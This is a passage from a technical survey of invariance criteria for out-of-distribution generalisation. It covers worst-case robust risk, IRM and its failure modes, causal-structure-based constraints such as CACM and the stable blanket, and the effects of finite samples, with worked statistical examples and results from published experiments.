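where A_e is the environment's shift, β* is the vector of causal coefficients, and a hidden variable may link the noise terms η and ξ. The training data determine β* only along the directions in which A_e varied. If an input never shifted, a learner cannot tell how much of its correlation with Y is causal. Several models then fit the training data equally well but imply different risks once that input shifts.

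The usual target is the robust risk, meaning the largest risk over the permitted shifts. It depends on β*, so in this setting the learner cannot compute it. Kostin and colleagues replace it with the worst-case robust risk, which is the largest robust risk over all the models that fit the training data. They bound the length of β*, since otherwise this quantity could be infinite. With one new direction of shift, the worst-case robust risk of a predictor b is

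(robust risk for the familiar shifts) + γ′(c + |b_new|)²

Here γ′ is the largest mean square of the new shift, b_new is the weight the predictor gives the input, and c is the largest absolute value the input's causal coefficient could have. Suppose c is 1 and anchor regression gives the input a weight of 0.5 because it was useful in training. The true coefficient could be −1, so each unit of shift could change the error by 1.5, and the added term is 2.25γ′. A predictor that ignores the input adds only γ′.

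Kostin and colleagues prove that ignoring the new directions is optimal once γ′ passes a threshold. For smaller shifts, the best predictor uses them partially. Anchor regression and DRIG are optimal only as γ′ approaches zero. Beyond the threshold, their disadvantage grows in proportion to γ′, unless the hidden variable has no effect along the new directions.

Their experiment used measurements of gene activity in single cells. For each of 28 target genes, they took the three most strongly correlated genes as inputs and trained on undisturbed cells plus cells in which one of the three inputs was knocked out. The test cells came from the same knockout, from knockouts of the other two inputs, or from mixtures. When the test contained only the training knockout, anchor regression and DRIG did best. When it included new knockouts, both did worse than ordinary least squares, and the gap between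 them and the minimiser of the worst-case robust risk widened as the share of new knockouts rose. The minimiser's error stayed fairly stable as the shifts grew stronger. The result is encouraging because real gene activity need not follow the linear model behind the theory, but the modeller still has to supply a bound on the causal coefficients and a guess at the strength of the new shifts.

### The reply from the worst case

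Kostin and colleagues justify worst-case guarantees by pointing to security and safety-critical uses, where someone may be trying to make the system fail. A predictor that works in 90% of environments does not protect against an opponent who can choose one from the other 10%. Kühne and colleagues' drivers, who repaint their cars to lower their premiums, are a mild example of such an opponent.

A quantile also does not depend on how bad the remaining cases are. In the table of five countries, the mixture's 80% quantile would still be 0.18 if its risk in the last country were 0.90 instead of 0.40. The average of the risks beyond the quantile would change, and Eastwood and colleagues discuss that variant. Anchor regression has a similar weakness when the modeller sets γ too low. In the two-gene example, the predictor with γ = 5 has a risk of 12.2 under a shift of t = 10, while the causal predictor's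 risk is still 5.

The causal predictor's guarantee holds for shifts in X of any size, but fails if H or Y's noise shifts. Every worst-case method must restrict which shifts can occur, and Eastwood and colleagues point out that such restrictions are hard to justify and impossible to test when the cause of the shifts is unknown. A modeller who expects an attacker therefore has to ask which variables the attacker can change. If these include Y or its hidden causes, letting γ grow without limit on data where only X shifted does not give the protection the modeller wants.

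## Which criterion fits which kind of shift

A list of what can change after deployment also helps a modeller choose between joint invariance, conditional invariance and the criteria in between. Kamath and colleagues conclude from their comparison of IRM and joint invariance that the right invariance depends on what one knows about 𝓔. In their two-cue example, joint invariance is preferable if θ can come close to 1/3 in future environments. It is not preferable if θ always stays below 0, even though the training data can be the same, because joint invariance then excludes the better cue.

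A modeller rarely knows the range of a parameter like θ, but more often knows something about how the data arise, such as whether a disease causes the features in an image or the features cause the disease. This knowledge largely determines which criterion to use.

### Three causal structures

Wang and Veitch start from a deep-learning system that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy at 11 clinics in Thailand. Its performance differed between clinics, partly because of room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops. These factors change the photograph but do not cause the disease, though they can be correlated with it, for instance if staff leave the light on more often for patients who see badly. Wang and Veitch attribute such a correlation to an unobserved common cause, and assume that environments differ only in how that cause is distributed.

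The stable part of the input is everything that would stay the same if the lighting had been different, such as the number of broken blood vessels. An ideal representation depends only on this part. A learner can't check this directly, because it never has the same photograph in different lighting, but it can compare distributions across environments. Wang and Veitch prove that only three families of causal structure fit their assumptions, and that each implies a different invariance for the stable part.

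| Structure | Example | Invariance of the stable part |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal: Y causes the stable part | A disease that damages blood vessels in the retina | Class-conditional |
| Confounded descendant: the stable part consists of Y's causes, and other inputs are affected by Y or share a hidden cause with it | Medical tests whose link to patient demographics varies between hospitals | Conditional |
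| Confounded outcome: the hidden common cause acts on Y itself, but not on the stable part | Whether readers call a product review helpful | Marginal |

Under the right causal structure, the ideal representation, which does not depend on the lighting, has the corresponding invariance. The invariance is still a weaker substitute for the ideal, because a representation can have it and depend on the lighting. Under the wrong causal structure, the ideal representation itself violates the invariance.

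A modeller who uses IRM can easily assume the wrong structure by accident. In the anti-causal case the class frequencies can change, so P(Y | Z) changes too, and IRM's constraint usually excludes the stable part. Wang and Veitch correct for this by weighting each example by P₀(Y)/P_e(Y), where P₀ is a fixed reference mix of classes. In the weighted data every environment has the same class mix, so the stable part satisfies joint invariance and therefore conditional invariance.

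The same weights do harm when the features cause the label. In the earlier example, a chemical raises the risk of an illness from 10% to 30%, and 20% of people are exposed in one city and 60% in another. The probability that an exposed person is ill is 0.3 in both cities, so exposure satisfies conditional invariance. If the modeller reweights each city to equal numbers of ill and healthy people, that probability becomes 0.72 in the first city and 0.60 in the second, and IRM would reject exposure as a feature. Wang and Veitch report that people who use IRM routinely rebalance the classes, often without documenting it, and that rebalancing is critical even for the toy example in the original IRM paper. They regard it as a change in the assumed causal structure, not a harmless way to make optimisation easier.

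### How much each structure guarantees

An invariant representation limits the risk better in some of the three cases than in others. For confounded descendants, the best predictor from the stable part is the same in every environment, which is the familiar case for conditional invariance.

In the anti-causal case, only the class mix can change the risk. If no class is more than M times as common in the new environment as in training, the risk grows at most M-fold. M is 1.2 when the share of cows moves from 50% to 60%, and 9 when it moves from 90% to 10%. In the second case, the error rate of the cut at −1.1 rose about sevenfold. Wang and Veitch think class frequencies usually change only slightly, so class-conditional invariance will often be enough for a robust predictor. They add that many benchmark tasks are anti-causal, although comparisons on them often omit methods that enforce class-conditional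 invariance.

For confounded outcomes, there is no guarantee without further assumptions. Suppose half of book reviews and half of electronics reviews are detailed, so the level of detail satisfies marginal invariance exactly. Readers call 90% of detailed and 60% of brief book reviews helpful, but only 60% of detailed and 10% of brief electronics reviews. A classifier trained on book reviews to predict helpfulness from the level of detail always predicts "helpful", which is wrong for 25% of book reviews and 65% of electronics reviews.

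A modeller can avoid choosing among the three structures by transforming each input in ways that change only the spurious factors, then training φ to give the same output for all versions of an input. If the transformations cover every value those factors can take, this recovers the best predictor on the stable part under any of the three structures. Wang and Veitch call this the gold standard but concede that it is generally unattainable because the spurious factors are unknown. Standard transformations can also change the label. For example, recolouring a photograph of a bird may make it show another species.

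### Choosing the constraint by how the data arise

Many datasets record some of the spurious factors, such as the scanner that took an image. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use these recorded attributes to pick the constraint. They assume that hidden features X_c cause Y and, together with the attributes, produce the input. An attribute can relate to the label in four ways, and each determines when X_c is independent of the attribute.

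| Relation of attribute to label | Example | X_c is independent of the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Hospitals stain tissue slides differently | Overall, and within each class |
| Causal: the label causes the attribute | A digit's label decides its colour | Within each class |
| Confounded: the two share a cause | Wealth affects both illness and the make of scanner | Overall, but not within each class |
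| Selected: both affect which examples enter the data | An archive favours ill patients and new scanners | Within each class |

The causal and confounded rows conflict. If the label decides a digit's colour, shape and colour are correlated through the label, and a representation uncorrelated with colour would have to discard information about the label. The correlation disappears among digits with the same label. With a shared cause, a correlation can instead appear only among examples with the same label. Suppose smoking also causes the illness and is unrelated to wealth. Smoking and the make of scanner are then uncorrelated among all patients but correlated among ill patients, because someone whose wealth put them at low risk is more likely to have fallen ill through smoking.

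No single independence constraint is therefore valid for every dataset, even when there is only one attribute. Kaur and colleagues also prove that a predictor must satisfy the same constraints as X_c to have a constant risk. If it violates them, its risk is higher in some environment with the same causal graph. These constraints are not sufficient, since an unrecorded attribute can still influence the predictor.

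In the simplest version of Kaur and colleagues' model, the distribution of X_c is the same in every environment. If there is also no selection, the joint distribution of Y and X_c is invariant too, which is why they can aim for a constant risk. If the distribution of X_c differs between environments, for example because one hospital sees more women, the constraints hold only within each environment.

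Data can show whether an attribute is independent of the label. It can distinguish the other three relations only under special conditions, including that the modeller observes every attribute, that the attributes correlated with the label are all of one type, and that X_c has the same distribution everywhere. Otherwise the modeller must specify which relation holds, which Kaur and colleagues argue is easier than drawing the full causal graph.

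### Experiments with right and wrong constraints

Their method, causally adaptive constraint minimisation (CACM), takes each attribute's type from the user and adds the matching penalty to ordinary training. They compared it with ERM and 14 other algorithms on three image collections: handwritten digits, small photographs of toys, and birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In each collection one attribute depended on the label, and in some versions a second varied independently of the label. The table gives accuracy in the unseen environment, or on the worst group for the birds.

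| Task | ERM | Best of the 14 others | CACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: colour | 30.9% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
| Digits: rotation | 61.9% | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Digits: both | 25.2% | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Toys: lighting | 65.5% | 66.7% | 85.4% |
| Toys: camera angle | 78.6% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Toys: both | 64.0% | 64.2% | 69.6% |
| Birds: background | 66.0% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Birds: background and weather | 37.0% | 64.7% | 70.5% |

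When the shifting attribute is independent of the label, the choice of algorithm hardly matters. When the label determines the attribute, CACM leads by 6 to 20 points. When both shifts occur at once in the digit data, CACM's accuracy is only four points above the 50% expected from guessing.

These gains come partly from extra information, since CACM uses the recorded colour or lighting of each picture, while most of the other algorithms are given only the environment it came from. Two of the others also match features within each class, as the theory recommends for the colour task, but across environments instead of across colours. They reached 29.4% and 30.8%, no better than ERM.

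A second experiment isolates the constraint. On the toys with shifting lighting, Kaur and colleagues gave the same method four different constraints.

| Features independent of lighting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall | 72.7% |
| Within each environment | 76.2% |
| Within each class | 79.7% |
| Within each class and environment (correct) | 85.4% |

Each environment contains different toys, so the distribution of X_c varies, and in theory the constraint in the last row should do best. On the digits, where every environment draws from the same distribution, conditioning on the environment as well as the class changed accuracy only from 69.7% to 70.4%. The ordering of the rows agrees with the theory, and the 13 points between the first and last are a fair estimate of how much the right constraint improves accuracy on the toys. But even the worst constraint beat all 14 other algorithms, which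 suggests that the lighting labels account for much of the lead. Kaur and colleagues also chose their settings with validation data from the test environment, so a learner without such data might do worse. The choice of settings matters more under a wrong constraint, since accuracy fell below 40% as the weight on the penalty grew.

### When several predictors are invariant

Even when there is good reason to choose conditional invariance, several predictors may satisfy it. The minimax theorem does not rank them, because it applies to each one over a different family of environments. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, compare them over a single family. They assume that the mechanism that produces Y is fixed, and divide the inputs into stable variables, whose mechanisms are also fixed, and mutable variables, whose mechanisms can change in any way.

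For each subset S′ of the stable variables they consider the predictor

f_S′(x) = E[Y | x_S′, do(x_M)]

do(x_M) means that someone sets the mutable variables to the values x_M from outside. These values then provide no evidence about Y by themselves, but they can still affect how to interpret the stable variables.

Suppose Y is an illness, and clinics use a blood test that works best on patients who have fasted. Ill patients find fasting harder, and clinics differ in how well they help them fast, so fasting is mutable. The test result depends on the illness and on fasting in the same way everywhere, so it is stable. If S′ contains the test result, the predictor takes account of whether the patient fasted when it uses the result, but it never uses a failure to fast as a sign of illness. If S′ is empty, it always predicts the overall share of ill patients.

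Liu and colleagues prove that the full set of stable variables has the lowest worst-case risk of any subset of them, provided that Y does not directly cause both a mutable variable and a stable variable downstream of it. Under this condition, the predictor reduces to an ordinary conditional mean, so the argument behind the minimax theorem applies. The blood test violates the condition because it is downstream of fasting and the illness also affects it directly.

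#### A case where less information is safer

Suppose 10% of patients are ill. The test is right for 90% of patients who fasted and 50% of those who didn't, whether they are ill or healthy. The predictor that uses the test gives a fasting patient a probability of illness of 0.5 after a positive result and 0.012 after a negative one, and gives all other patients 0.1. The predictor without the test gives everyone 0.1, and its mean squared error is 0.09 at every clinic.

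Liu and colleagues prove that the worst environment is always one where each mutable variable is a fixed function of its causes. Here the illness is the only cause of fasting, so checking four clinics is enough to find the worst case.

| Who fasts | Error with the test | Error without the test |
|---|---|---|
| Only ill patients | 0.041 | 0.090 |
| Everyone | 0.055 | 0.090 |
| Nobody | 0.090 | 0.090 |
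| Only healthy patients | 0.104 | 0.090 |

At the last clinic, the test does not help ill patients, because none of them fasted, and it gives one healthy patient in ten a false alarm. The test therefore raises the worst-case error, although it lowers the error or leaves it unchanged at the other three clinics. Liu and colleagues prove the same point with a rarer condition, which affects one case in a thousand.

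The predictor without the test is also jointly invariant because it uses no features. The stricter criterion again gives the lower worst-case risk, but only if clinics like the last one can exist, and it requires giving up all of the information.

#### Estimating the worst case

When there are many variables, nobody can list every possible environment. Liu and colleagues instead estimate the fixed mechanisms from the training data and train a neural network to set the mutable variables, as a function of their causes, to maximise the loss of f_S′. They repeat this for different subsets S′ and keep the one with the smallest maximum loss. Many subsets are equivalent because, given the variables they share, the rest are irrelevant to Y, so the search needs only one subset from each group of equivalent subsets.

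They applied the method to 757 people from a study of Alzheimer's disease, predicting a score for everyday functioning from the volumes of brain regions, genetic information and other patient data. The environments were seven age groups, randomly split three times into four for training and three for testing. The causal graph they estimated violates the graphical condition because the disease affects the medial temporal lobe both directly and through the hippocampus, which is mutable. Grouping equivalent subsets cut the search from about 33.6 million subsets to 25,307, and the running time from an estimated 6.4 years to 42 hours.

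| Method | Largest error in any test age group | Standard deviation of the error across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression on all inputs | 1.399 | 0.299 |
| IRM | 1.223 | 0.177 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 1.176 | 0.155 |
| Anchor regression | 1.138 | 0.159 |
| Stable subset with the lowest validation loss | 1.069 | 0.129 |
| Stable subset with the lowest estimated worst case | 0.890 | 0.038 |

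The methods in the last two rows choose from the same kind of predictor and differ only in how they choose. Subsets with a lower validation loss tended to have a higher worst-case error, as expected if the validation data resemble the easier clinics in the example. The evidence is limited, though. The age groups contain 27 to 240 people, and on simulated data that also violated the condition, the two rules gave almost the same worst-case error, 1.101 and 1.079.

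### The stable blanket

Liu and colleagues compare predictors only within their stable class. Kühne and colleagues ask when an invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case risk among all predictors, invariant or not. Their candidate uses the stable blanket of Y, which they build from the causal graph. Call the children of Y (its direct effects) that environments can alter, together with everything downstream of those children, the forbidden descendants. The stable blanket then contains

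- the direct causes of Y,
- the children of Y that are not forbidden,
- the other direct causes of those children.

For a lung disease, the blanket could contain smoking, a blood marker that the disease raises, and kidney function, which also affects the marker and so helps a doctor interpret it. It would not contain the patient's pharmacy bill or the drugs a hospital prescribes for the disease.

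P(Y | stable blanket) is the same in every environment. Kühne and colleagues prove that, in each environment, the predictor based on the stable blanket has the lowest risk of all predictors that avoid the forbidden descendants, so it is never worse than the predictor based on the direct causes alone. This strengthens an earlier result, which concerned only the average risk among invariant sets.

A predictor that uses forbidden descendants can do better in some environments. For the blanket's predictor to still have the lowest worst-case risk, 𝓔 must contain strong interventions. For every environment e there must be another, e′, where the blanket's variables have the same distribution as in e, but the forbidden descendants add no information about Y given the other inputs. The proof is then like that of the minimax theorem. No other predictor has lower risk in e′ than the blanket's predictor,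 whose risk is the same in e′ as in e.

A simpler pair of assumptions also suffices. Environments must be able to replace each alterable child of Y with pure noise, and the graph must meet the same condition as in Liu and colleagues' theorem. When the graph condition holds, the blanket's predictor is identical to the one that uses all stable variables.

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, allow hidden variables that affect both the inputs and Y. They show that predicting from the causal function has the lowest worst-case risk when interventions on the inputs can be arbitrary, but not always when the interventions have limited strength. In the two-gene example, anchor regression had a lower risk than the causal coefficient under moderate shifts. They add that when interventions push the inputs beyond the range of the training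 data, any guarantee needs strong assumptions about the function that links X to Y, for example that it continues in a straight line. Invariance does not remove that need, because P(Y | Z) can be the same in every environment and still be unknown at values of Z that never occurred in training.

#### When a predictor that is not invariant wins

An example from Kühne and colleagues has the same causal graph as the blood test. Half of the patients are ill. The test is always right for patients who fasted and wrong with probability p < 1/2 for those who did not, whether or not they are ill. The way fasting depends on illness can vary arbitrarily between environments.

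Fasting is an alterable child of Y, and the test result is downstream of fasting, so the stable blanket excludes both and is empty. Its predictor gives everyone a probability of 0.5, so the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast, is 1/4 at every clinic.

Now consider a predictor that uses both inputs. For patients who fasted, it repeats the test result and is never wrong. For the others it predicts 1 − p after a positive result and p after a negative one. A patient who did not fast gets a correct result with probability 1 − p, which gives a squared error of p², and a wrong one with probability p, which gives (1 − p)². The expected error for such a patient, ill or healthy, is

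(1 − p) · p² + p · (1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

The risk at any clinic is p(1 − p) times the share of patients who did not fast, so it is at most p(1 − p). For p = 0.1 that is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the stable blanket. The inputs are not conditionally invariant, because the probability of illness given the test result and fasting depends on who fasts at each clinic. The predictor that uses them still has lower risk than the invariant predictor in every environment.

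Even under strong interventions, the blanket does not give the best worst-case predictor here, because the test still provides information however a clinic changes fasting. Kühne and colleagues prove that for every graph that violates the condition, some model with that graph has a predictor with a lower worst-case squared error than the blanket's.

The best predictor here is also the one Liu and colleagues' formula gives when S′ contains the test. Their counterexample has the same graph, but in it that predictor does worse than the constant. A modeller can therefore tell from the graph that the stable blanket is a safe choice, but when the condition fails, the best choice depends on quantities such as how common the illness is and how reliable the test is.

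#### The light tunnel

Kühne and colleagues tested these ideas on a physical device, a tunnel with a coloured light source and sensors for infrared and visible light at three positions. They computed a binary label from the first infrared sensor and predicted it from the colour settings and the other sensor readings. An opponent who wanted low predictions could choose among up to 49 settings that altered the two sensors at the third position.

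The opponent could substantially lower the average prediction when the predictor used all the variables, and this predictor had the largest error when many settings were available. The opponent had almost no influence on the predictors based on invariant sets.

Choosing the right invariant set was harder. In the graph derived from the device's published description, the stable blanket contains only the colour settings. But statistical tests on the training data rejected some of the independences this graph implies, and Kühne and colleagues suspect that a hidden factor, such as background light, influences all the sensors. If so, the blanket also contains the two sensors at the second position, and the predictor that included them had a lower error in the reference setting. A procedure that searches for invariant and predictive subsets chose exactly this larger set from three training environments,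 without a graph. The experiment covers one device and one label, and the opponent aimed for low predictions rather than large errors, so it does not test the worst-case theorem. It does illustrate that a slightly wrong graph can reduce accuracy, and that data from several environments can correct the mistake.

### Shifts and the criteria they support

The table matches each kind of shift to the criterion with the best support, including those from earlier sections.

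| What may change | What must stay the same | Criterion it supports | What happens to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the link between the label and unstable features | Joint distribution of the label and the stable features | Joint invariance | Constant |
| Class frequencies | Features given the class | Class-conditional invariance, with reweighting if the new class mix is known | Varies with the class mix, up to the largest per-class risk |
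| How common the causes of Y, or hard examples, are | Y given the features | Conditional invariance, or a comparison of weighted or excess risks | Rises where hard examples are common |
| Noise in Y | Mean of Y given its causes | A fixed mean, or equal risks if the effects of Y are stable | Varies for the fixed mean, constant for equal risks |
| A hidden cause of Y | Distribution of the features | Marginal invariance | No guarantee |
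| Direct effects of Y, by any amount | Mechanisms of Y and the stable variables | Conditional invariance with the stable blanket, if the graph meets the condition; otherwise an estimate of each candidate's worst case | Varies with the distribution of the blanket's variables |
| Inputs, by a limited amount in directions seen in training | A linear model | Anchor regression or DRIG, without exact invariance | Bounded up to the chosen strength |
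| Several recorded attributes of different types | Y given its causes | A separate independence constraint for each attribute | Constant only if the causes keep their distribution and no unrecorded attribute matters |

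## Finding an invariance from training data: theory and experiments

Every criterion in that table describes a relation that holds in all of 𝓔, but a learner can check it only on finite samples from the training environments. A relation that holds in those environments may fail in others, and a training method may miss a relation that holds in all of 𝓔. Both problems affect joint and conditional invariance, though not always equally.

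### When an invariance carries over to new environments

Kamath and colleagues index the distributions in 𝓔 by a parameter θ and ask when an invariance that holds for some values of θ holds for all of them. Even if the distribution changes gradually with θ, the invariance may not extend to all values. Their counterexample uses the two bits again, with θ between 0 and 1. For θ up to 1/4, the shape is wrong in 10% of the pictures, while the colour's error rate rises from 0 to 30%. Beyond 1/4, the colour's error rate stays at 30% and the shape's rises from 10% towards 100%.

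A learner could train on infinitely many environments, one for every θ below 1/4, and still generalise badly. The shape is invariant across all of them, and the predictor 0.8X₁ has a loss of 0.18 in each. As θ approaches 1, its loss approaches 1.62, compared with 0.5 for a predictor that ignores the input. Requiring joint invariance would not help, because the joint distribution of shape and label is also the same in every training environment.

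Invariance across the training environments is more likely to extend to the whole family if the probabilities are analytic functions of θ, which means that a power series describes them around every point. The values of such a function on a short interval determine it everywhere, so it cannot be constant on one interval and vary elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues prove that if inputs and outcomes also take finitely many values, then for almost any two training environments, every predictor that satisfies IRM's condition in both satisfies it in the whole family.

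The proof considers the groups into which a representation can sort the inputs. Within any group, the mean of Y is a ratio of two analytic functions of θ. If that mean varies with θ, the pairs of θ at which it is equal have measure zero, so it differs between two randomly chosen values of θ. Because the number of possible groups is finite, one random pair is enough to detect every group where the mean varies. The same argument covers joint invariance, since the probability that X falls in a given group and Y takes a given value is also analytic in θ.

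The word "almost" matters if the modeller does not choose the environments at random. Suppose a cue is right with probability 0.9 − (θ − 0.5)². It is right 86% of the time at both θ = 0.3 and θ = 0.7, but 65% of the time at θ = 0. A modeller who collected data only at 0.3 and 0.7 would wrongly conclude that the cue is stable.

A finite set of environments also cannot show that a family is analytic, since a family that behaves differently outside those environments could fit the same data. For continuous inputs, the proof needs a whole range of training values of θ, and Kamath and colleagues do not know whether a finite number could be enough.

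### How many environments it takes

Two environments can be enough in these examples because a single number describes each one, but real environments differ in many ways. Rosenfeld and colleagues study how many environments a learner needs when only the class means ±μ_e and the variance σ_e² of the d_e environmental features Z_e change. If the input is a linear function of the stable and environmental features and φ is linear, IRM recovers the stable features when the number of training environments E is larger than d_e, apart from degenerate cases. If E is at most d_e and the means are linearly independent, IRM's best solution uses environmental features.

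To see why, take a weighted sum of the environmental features, p·Z_e, where the squared weights add up to 1. If the classes are equally common, the log-odds of the label given this sum are 2(p·μ_e/σ_e²) times its value. One classifier is therefore optimal in every training environment if

p·μ_e = c·σ_e² for some constant c and all training environments e

This is a system of E equations with d_e unknown weights, so it has a solution when E is at most d_e. A predictor that adds the resulting weighted sum to Z_c satisfies IRM's constraint and has lower training risk, so IRM selects it over one that uses Z_c alone. Each additional environment removes one such combination.

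An invented example has one stable feature, with class means ±1, and two environmental features, the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the sky. All variances are 1 and the classes are equally common. The cows' means for the two environmental features are (2, 1) in the first training country and (1, 2) in the second. Neither environmental feature is stable, but their sum has the same distribution among cows in both countries, and likewise among camels. A classifier that combines this sum with the stable feature misclassifies about 1% of the training pictures, compared with 16% for a classifier that uses only the stable feature. In a third country, where the cows' means are (−2, −1), the combined classifier misclassifies 93%.

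The sum is jointly invariant in training, so it also meets the stricter criterion. Joint invariance does better if the countries also differ in the variance σ_e². The within-class variance of any linear representation that gives weight to the environmental features then changes between the two countries. Two environments are therefore enough for joint invariance in this model, however many environmental features there are, while IRM still needs more than d_e environments. This advantage depends on every environmental feature having the same variance.

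Rosenfeld and colleagues doubt that E exceeds d_e in most practical settings. The PACS benchmark, for example, has three training environments, and a photograph has far more than two features that could vary with its source.

#### Non-linear representations

The counting argument can fail completely for a flexible network. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that returns only the stable features when an input's environmental features lie near one of the training means, and all features otherwise. With 1,000 environmental features of variance 1, a typical picture is about 32 units from its class mean, and balls of radius 39 around the means miss fewer than one training picture in 10¹³.

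On the training data this representation is practically indistinguishable from the stable features, and its IRMv1 penalty is practically zero. In a new environment whose means lie far outside the balls, the representation behaves like ERM on nearly every input. If the environmental correlations also reverse strongly enough, it misclassifies more than 97% of inputs.

Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to alternatives to IRM such as V-REx. The result also applies to joint invariance, because the joint distribution of label and representation differs from that of the label and the stable features only on the rare pictures outside the balls. The construction shows that no amount of agreement between a few training environments can rule out such a network unless the modeller restricts φ, though it does not show that training would find one.

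### IRMv1 and how it can fail

IRM's constraint is difficult to enforce even when the right invariance is available, because checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore train with IRMv1, in which φ(X) is the prediction itself and w is a constant that multiplies it:

minimise Σ_e [R_e(φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w · φ) at w = 1)²]

With λ = 0 this is ERM. As λ grows, it approaches minimising training risk over the predictors that satisfy E_e[φY] = E_e[φ²] in every training environment, the condition that Huh and Baidya criticise.

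Kamath and colleagues show what can go wrong with two training environments, (α, β) = (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25). The shape is now the stronger cue in both, since it is wrong in only 10% of the pictures. Write a = 1 − 2α and b_e = 1 − 2β_e for the correlations of shape and colour with the label. For a predictor w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ the condition becomes

w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ab_e = w₁a + w₂b_e

Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves 2w₁w₂a = w₂. One solution is w₂ = 0, which gives the shape-only predictor or the constant 0. The other is w₁ = 1/(2a), and then

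w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²))

This square root is real only if α is below about 0.146 or above 0.854. The standard example, with α = 0.25, therefore has no such extra solutions. With α = 0.1 there are extra solutions, and the one with a positive w₂ is the predictor 0.625X₁ + 0.331X₂ from earlier. It has a lower training loss than the shape-only predictor. Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, provided this derivation.

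The table gives the losses for large λ. Kamath and colleagues report a loss of 0.28 for ERM in the test environment, but the ERM predictions they list give 0.30.

| Predictor | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Colour wrong 20% (training) | Colour wrong 25% (training) | Colour wrong 90% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
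| IRMv1, large λ | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Constant 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Raising λ makes the predictor rely more on the colour, although the penalty is meant to reduce that reliance. Adding training environments would not help either if the colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each. The reliance on colour harms only the predictors' confidence, because all three trained predictors have the same sign as the shape and so misclassify the same 10% of pictures.

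The predictor that IRMv1 finds here is neither conditionally nor jointly invariant, so the example counts against the approximation, not against conditional invariance. A learner that enforced either criterion exactly would choose the shape. A learner that required equal risks would also choose it, because the losses of IRMv1's predictor differ between the training environments.

The effect is milder in neural networks trained on coloured digits. Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks per method with random settings. With α = 0.25, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. With α = 0.1, the two did about equally well, although the theory predicts that IRMv1 does worse. IRMv1's disadvantage became more visible when a network processed shape and colour in separate branches, which is closer to the two-bit example.

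#### One optimum for the wrong objective

IRM treats a feature as stable if one classifier is optimal in every training environment. This inference depends on a loss that measures prediction. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to an objective that rewards representations in which each class occupies its own direction. It requires one linear transformation of the representation to be optimal for this objective in every training environment.

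In their example, a stable feature always matches the label and an environmental feature differs from it in a fraction δ of cases. The environmental feature passes the test for any set of values of δ. The objective measures how well the directions separate the classes, but not which class lies in which direction. If δ is 1% in training and 99% in a new environment, the objective has the same value in both, but the classifier's error rate rises from 1% to 99%.

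Checking P(Y | Z) or P(Y, Z) directly would show that the feature is not invariant if δ differed between two training environments. Zhou and colleagues also prove a bound on the change in error rate between environments with the same class shares, and this bound agrees with the earlier one for approximate joint invariance.

### Sampling noise

The results so far assume that the learner knows each training distribution exactly. With a finite sample, every estimated correlation is slightly off, and Kamath and colleagues point out that very likely no useful predictor will then be exactly invariant on the data.

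They illustrate this with three training environments in which the shape is wrong 25% of the time and the colour 10%, 20% and 30%. To imitate sampling, they shift these rates slightly, so that the shape is wrong in 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% of the pictures. One would expect a shift of half a percentage point with about 7,500 pictures per environment. With the shifted rates, IRMv1's limiting condition excludes the shape, and only the constant 0 remains.

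IRMv1 with a moderate λ still works despite the noise, because it tolerates small violations. As λ grows, its solution stays close to the noiseless one up to a point and then abruptly becomes the constant. λ must therefore be large enough to discourage the use of colour but small enough to allow the use of shape, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it. Joint invariance needs a similar tolerance, since the observed frequencies of shapes and labels will also differ slightly between any two samples.

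One remedy is to accept a classifier whose risk in each environment is within ε of the best. Kamath and colleagues suggest this for exact IRM but leave open how to implement it. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, analyse a relaxed version of IRMv1's condition, in which the squared slopes must sum to at most ε instead of zero. They study linear and polynomial models in which Y causes some inputs or shares hidden causes with them. This method comes within a distance of order √ε of the predictor based on the stable features, and the sample it needs grows as 1/ε², so halving the distance takes about sixteen times as much data. ERM does not converge to this predictor even with unlimited data.

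The guarantee also requires on the order of nᵖ environments for n inputs and polynomials of degree p. A quadratic model with ten inputs would need roughly a hundred.

Under covariate shift, by contrast, Ahuja and colleagues find that IRM and ERM approach the same predictor and need similar amounts of data. Experiments on four coloured-digit datasets agreed with the theory. IRM did much better than ERM on the three where a hidden cause or the label produced the colour, and neither method was clearly better on the one with covariate shift.

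These results don't help to choose between conditional and joint invariance. Ahuja and colleagues assume that the variance of Y given the stable features is the same for every feature value and environment. The stable predictor therefore has a constant risk, as it does with additive noise. Kamath and colleagues' two cues violate this assumption.

### Networks that fit their training data perfectly

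Modern networks often have enough parameters to classify every training example correctly, which researchers call interpolation. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that interpolation can make invariance unattainable. In their linear model the two classes are equally common and the input is

X = Y·μ_c + θY·μ_s + noise

The vector μ_c is the core signal, and μ_s is a spurious signal whose strength θ varies by environment between −1 and 1. A linear classifier is invariant if it gives no weight to the direction μ_s. The learner has samples from two environments and far more input dimensions than examples.

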